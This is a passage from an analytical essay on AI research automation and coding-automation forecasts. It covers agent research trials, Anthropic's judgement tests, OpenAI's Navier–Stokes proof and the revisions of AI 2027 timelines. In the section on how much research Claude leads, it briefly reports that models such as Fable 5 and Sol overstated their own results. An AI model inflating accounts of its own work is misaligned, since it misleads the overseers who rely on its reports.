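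The test covers one invention, and Epoch chose it because it had worked. Most human attempts to beat a strong baseline also fail, so a fair comparison would include how often researchers succeed with the same computing budget. Owen and Bye add that the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research without a score, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a type of model that works on tables differs in character from its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers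 then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses also resembled the ones the researchers had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never returned to them, though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of the intended kind existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

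Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. So they had a fairly good idea of what was wrong but did not work out how to fix it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might therefore be useful for training better researchers, but both papers were poor, so the result doesn't distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one that rejects everything.

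Some failures had nothing to do with judgement. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a clear nine-page limit, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a repeat of the second project, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. That is a reason to read its interpretation carefully, but it doesn't account for the page limit or the five-hour exploration. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they could not fix, and so underrated them on this point.

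The agents also had an easier task than a researcher normally does, because someone had already chosen a question worth asking.

### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgement, choosing what to do next. It gave Claude real research sessions up to the point where the researcher chose a step that later proved to be a mistake. Mythos Preview picked a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes everyday research as largely a series of such decisions, and infers that the gap between an assistant and a researcher is closing fast.

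The improvement is evidence of better judgement, but the test compares Claude with researchers only on decisions where they took a wrong turn. If a researcher made 100 decisions and 10 were wrong turns, Claude would improve on about six of those 10. If it also chose worse than the researcher on seven of the other 90, replacing the researcher would do more harm than good. A fairer test would include decisions that went well.

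Newer tests give agents more freedom, and the results are less encouraging. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was good enough to use. It also had models score philosophical arguments in November 2026, and they did worse than people. The same month, Synthetic Sciences released FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models it tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

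OpenAI's account of its own agents fits this pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### A theorem as the contrast case

Two days after that announcement, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

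The institute's description of the problem specifies exactly which results would count as a solution, but not the method for reaching them. Parnas expected machines to handle this kind of specification badly. The proof is also written in a form that a computer can check line by line, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

| | Navier–Stokes | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
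|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prove an exact statement | Beat a score with a new technique | Answer a research question |
| Judge | A proof checker | A noisy score, and people who check for tricks | Researchers who had studied the question |
| Resources | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 3,000 chip-hours per model | Six days and $3,000 of model use per question |
| Result | Proved | At most 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjustment | Two rejections |

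The agents did worse as the goal became less exact, which the sceptics' explanation predicts. But the resources also differed. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, compared with 144 hours for one agent working for six days. The models and subjects were different too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the specification.

The difference in resources partly results from the difference in goals. When a computer can recognise a correct proof, it makes sense to have thousands of agents try thousands of approaches, because nobody has to read the failures. Ten thousand draft papers on chatbot personas would be much less useful, since an expert would have to find the good one. An exact goal also helps training by allowing automatic rewards. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics,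 and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

The contrast supports a modified version of the sceptics' claim. Agents can do without detailed instructions if they can reliably tell whether they have succeeded. COBOL and CASE tools needed those instructions, so their history is a poor guide to research where success can be reliably checked, and a somewhat better guide to research where it can't.

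A missing specification still doesn't explain why the models that knew about SDPO could not match it, or why agents exceeded a page limit. The source of the ideas in the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people helped choose which approach to try, even though the problem was stated exactly.

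### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of all its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

Models that overstate their own results, as Fable 5 and Sol did, may also overstate how much of a project another copy of the model led. This bias would matter less for the trend if it was the same in both months. If the raters reported double the true share each time, for example, the true figure would still have risen from under 0.5% to 13%.

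The estimate combines engineering and research, which is a bigger difficulty. If three-quarters of the work is engineering, Claude could reach 26% by leading about a third of the engineering and none of the research. The estimate is good evidence that Anthropic delegates far more than it did in February, but it doesn't establish that Claude chooses what to investigate.

Anthropic argues that progress could speed up a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Brooks's arithmetic, if that share were 5% and Claude did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. But people who run 20 times as many experiments have 20 times as many results to interpret, so setting direction would probably take more work than the original 5%.

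In October 2026, METR used confidential information to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic overall. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

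If METR's estimate is right, AI was already speeding up AI research considerably when agents still failed most tests of open-ended judgement. Forecasting faster research therefore requires much weaker assumptions than forecasting that AI will do all of it. The lack of a specification is a reason to discount forecasts of full automation, because somebody or something must still choose the questions and recognise a good answer. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that research will speed up, since a company can have people make those decisions and agents do the rest of the work.

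## What AI forecasters have concluded

The forecasters who explicitly used the record of past predictions mostly studied AI as a whole. Davidson counted the years since 1956 as failed trials, Hanson asked what made the current boom different from earlier ones, and Muehlhauser studied old predictions to find out whether past hype should count against new ones. People who publish dates for automated coding tend to start from current trends instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, lists trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and "previous forecasting successes" as its basis. It doesn't list the failures of earlier forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has revised its dates several times since, and its updates of April and August 2026 don't mention compilers, CASE tools or any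 other past wave of automatic programming.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which the leading AI company starts using superhuman coders widely in March 2027. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance, were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2029.

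The medians moved later during 2025. In December the group published a new model of AI progress, and by January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected automated coding in late 2029 and Eli Lifland in early 2032. Kokotajlo attributed the shift to better modelling and slightly slower progress than expected.

Three months later, both forecasters expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it in mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo now assumed doubled every four months rather than every 5.5. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change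 alone makes his date about six months earlier.

The group also gave some weight to repeated statements by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was close. It argued that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is correct, but the researchers' confidence is strong evidence only if they would have sounded much less confident had the milestone been further off.

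In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again. The bigger change was in the method.

### Kokotajlo's simple model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. They did so because their group's earlier model, which used time horizons, had to assume how long a horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to human engineers. Nobody knows the right length, or whether there is one.

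An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. The simplest version of the model assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *A* the uplift of an Automated Coder and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The uplift reaches 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

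| Uplift today | Doubling time | Threshold | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

If today's uplift is only 1.2, the gain is 0.2, a fifth of Kokotajlo's estimate. With the gain doubling every five months, it would take 2.3 doublings to reach his estimate of 1, which delays the forecast by only about a year. Someone who finds current tools disappointing but accepts the rest of the model should therefore still expect an Automated Coder in 2029. Slower growth would delay the forecast more. If the gain takes ten months to double instead of five, the wait doubles too.

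Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on METR's second trial of developers. At the high end, an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Todd doubts that figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because the survey was informal and biased towards heavy users, and because engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites an estimate of about 1.6 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

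The doubling time also comes partly from these surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or doubled about every two months. The group raised this to 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued that exaggeration by the staff would distort the rate only if it was increasing. That holds if they always overstate the gain by the same factor, but if they became more enthusiastic as the models improved, the true doubling time is longer.

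The model also assumes that the gain keeps growing until it reaches the threshold. By Brooks's arithmetic, an uplift of 20 requires AI to remove at least 95% of the engineers' coding work, and an uplift of 32, the median threshold in the group's full model, requires about 97%. Earlier tools stopped well short of this. A forecaster who extended the early growth curve of compilers would have predicted the end of programming, but high-level languages gave only a roughly fivefold gain.

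The full model treats the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. This choice reflects the view that people are unlikely to remain better at some important coding tasks forever. That may well be right in the long run, but it is an assumption about what agents will eventually be able to do, and the survey data can't confirm it. The history of automatic programming is best applied to this assumption. It is a reason to allow for growth that levels off at an uplift of 5 or 10, at least for some years, but hardly a reason to change the estimate of today's uplift.

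Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because extrapolating uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave him roughly the same date. The three methods use different data, but he guessed the inputs for all of them. The group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. The agreement therefore deserves less weight than it would if the three forecasts were independent.

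### Allowances for unknown errors

All three forecasters adjusted the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's estimates of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and reduced them to 60% and 80%. Halstead's reasons were that the input data were rough, that poor reasoning or misalignment might hold agents back, and that there might be problems nobody had thought of.

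Halstead made this discount without naming a reference class. Lowering the probability for the earlier date from 70% to 60% divides the odds by about 1.6, much less than the factor of 3.5 between the mildest and harshest ways of counting the six old waves. Lowering the probability for the later date from 90% to 80% divides the odds by 2.25. This heavier discount makes sense if the worry is that some unknown obstacle will stop progress for a long time.

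Lifland also moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and because good training data might become scarce. One such mistake had made the growth curve for time horizons too steep in a graph published with *AI 2027*. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when a model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model better.

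All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen must also allow for delays from laws, pauses or other deliberate slowdowns.

### The November 2026 revision

A surprise in the opposite direction followed in November, when METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

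They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the new forecast is right, the 2030 date for a superhuman coder and the December 2028 date, which Lifland had thought too early, were both too late. Unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early, so they are a better reason to widen its range than to move it later.

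The new date rests on several methods. Most of the simple extrapolations give the second half of 2027, while extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also looked at only those simulated futures from its full model in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and found a median date of February 2027. But the model had given the present situation less than a 4% chance, so it may also be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the miss highly preliminary, and published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

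METR's finding impressed others too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that simply extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that "past predictive failures are not what is important", meaning forecasters' failure to react earlier to what AI companies were reporting. The remark also describes the practice of the group fairly well, since the group replaced its date when new measurements came in and did not ask how often such dates had been wrong.

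*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed objection. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he now thinks much of the acceleration may come from extra computing power for experiments, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. He also doubts what Anthropic staff said in informal polls in October 2026, that the latest model made their own work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts its researchers would agree with that.

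OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli infers a speedup of about 1.3 times, but he expects the true figure to be higher. The survey compared the latest models with an older AI model, so the speedup over having no AI must be larger.

These estimates cover research as well as coding, but when they are put into Kokotajlo's formula, the resulting date depends heavily on which one is used. Starting in October 2026, an uplift of 12 gives an Automated Coder within four months, while an uplift of 1.3 gives one in 30 months, around April 2029. Tadepalli's objection is therefore strong against a forecast of 2027 but much weaker against a forecast of some time before 2030.

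### FutureSearch

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coders to arrive later, in 2032. Five of its forecasters reached that date after studying Kokotajlo and Lifland's models and making their own versions. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the AI companies and government intervention to slow progress.

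FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviewed the forecast in April and moved it to 2031. It still considered the scenario's date of March 2027 unlikely, but it found an impressive number of events that resembled the story. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, as an AI in *AI 2027* does, and Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations. The update also compared the story's account of government pressure on AI companies with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

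The reviewer admits that it is hard to score a story for accuracy. Such resemblances are some evidence that the authors understand the industry, but a story can be right about politics and hacking and still be wrong about when coders become unnecessary. FutureSearch doesn't cite earlier waves of automatic programming either. Its three reasons for delay all concern how AI companies operate now, and it began to doubt them after a year in which those factors caused less delay than it had expected.

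### Superforecasters and expert panels

Panels of forecasters expect general automation much later. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey round from April and May, which defined artificial general intelligence as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

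The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it does, the median expert expected agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

These dates are not forecasts of automated coding, because an AI could replace software engineers long before it outperformed most lawyers, accountants and managers. Respondents must also predict what a panel will say, which they may confuse with their own views. The institute had to revise an earlier report after a critic found an error involving a question framed this way, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

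The same panel forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Naam roughly estimates that OpenAI's best models had already reached about nine hours on METR's scale by November 2026.

Panel members have changed their minds slowly. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology like electricity. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

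The panel doesn't expect junior jobs to disappear. People with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new staff at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023 and 7% by late 2025, when the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. This fits the view that history is better evidence about jobs than about capability, although the panel's poor record on coding benchmarks is a reason for caution about its longer forecasts.

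### How recent forecasts have fared

Many forecasts about language models give dates and quantities, which forecasts in earlier waves mostly lacked, so researchers can now score them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares predictions with results on a difficult programming benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and Cotra (2026) revisits one of her forecasts after seven weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

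| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Too late |
| Expert panel, late 2025: 33% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too late |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026: an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Too late |
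| Cotra, January 2026: a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Too late |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | Too late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: how much AI speeds up AI software research | Well behind the scenario | Too early |
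| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025: AI will soon write 90% of code | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Too early |

The forecast about mathematics comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers that also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives a few years, each with a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, but no reasonable choice would move the forecast from 2054 to 2026.

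An older contest shows the same tendency. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts predicted AI progress, among other things. In September 2025 the institute reported that both groups' short-term forecasts had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had also given only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI existed, while the five AI specialists gave 9%. That question is still unresolved.

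Some of the misses are less significant than they look. The panel's programming benchmark used only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Todd's comparison also covers mostly benchmarks and revenue, which have risen fast. Todd and other forecasters who expected no large effect on the economy or employment by now were right.

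*AI 2027* had a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 75%, what takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and by August the group estimated 70% to 90%. Within the average, revenue was ahead, but the speedup of AI software research, which matters most for automated coding, was much further behind than the rest. This was partly because the authors had since decided they had overestimated the speedup at the start.

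Outsiders can score the scenario much lower by using a different measure. Time horizons kept pace with the curve the authors had meant to publish, but Naam estimates that the scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as the ones agents achieved on real work at OpenAI and Google, again at 80% success.

Company leaders also expected progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts Amodei's prediction as missed because it was due by 2025, but Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code about 18 months after he made it. The share is probably lower among programmers in general, because Anthropic uses its own agents unusually heavily. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

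By September 2026 the website had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks and counted only one as correct, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because it looks for the loudest predictions, its record is bound to look worse than that of forecasters in general. Vague wording also leaves room for disagreement. The website counts the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own claim that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees" to be fairly accurate.

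Anthropic's boldest forecast, of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is not yet due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says the forecast is unlikely to come true. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner, would have been better.

### Which record should count for more

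The record of recent AI forecasts is a better guide to how fast coding agents will improve than the record of older automatic-programming forecasts. The recent forecasts concern the same technology and have numbers and dates, whereas vendors' promises from forty years ago have to be reconstructed. The recent record supports discounting some forecasters but not others. Progress ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so its timeline needed to be a third longer. Company leaders' timelines needed to be up to three times as long. Superforecasters and most experts already predicted progress too late, so discounting their forecasts would have made them less accurate.

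Counting each miss separately overstates the evidence, because many forecasts were wrong in the same direction for the same reason. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He and others guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If growth slowed in 2027, many of the revised forecasts would be too early, again for the same reason.

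The settled forecasts concern test scores, revenue and the share of code that AI writes, not whether a company no longer needs its software engineers. High-level languages also did very well on comparable measures, yet companies still needed programmers.

The newer record is much better evidence about the doubling time in Kokotajlo's formula than the history of COBOL or CASE tools. That older history is relevant to whether the gain keeps doubling until it reaches 20. A forecaster can use both records by accepting the fast growth while keeping some probability for a long period when agents do nearly all the coding but companies still would not give up their engineers.
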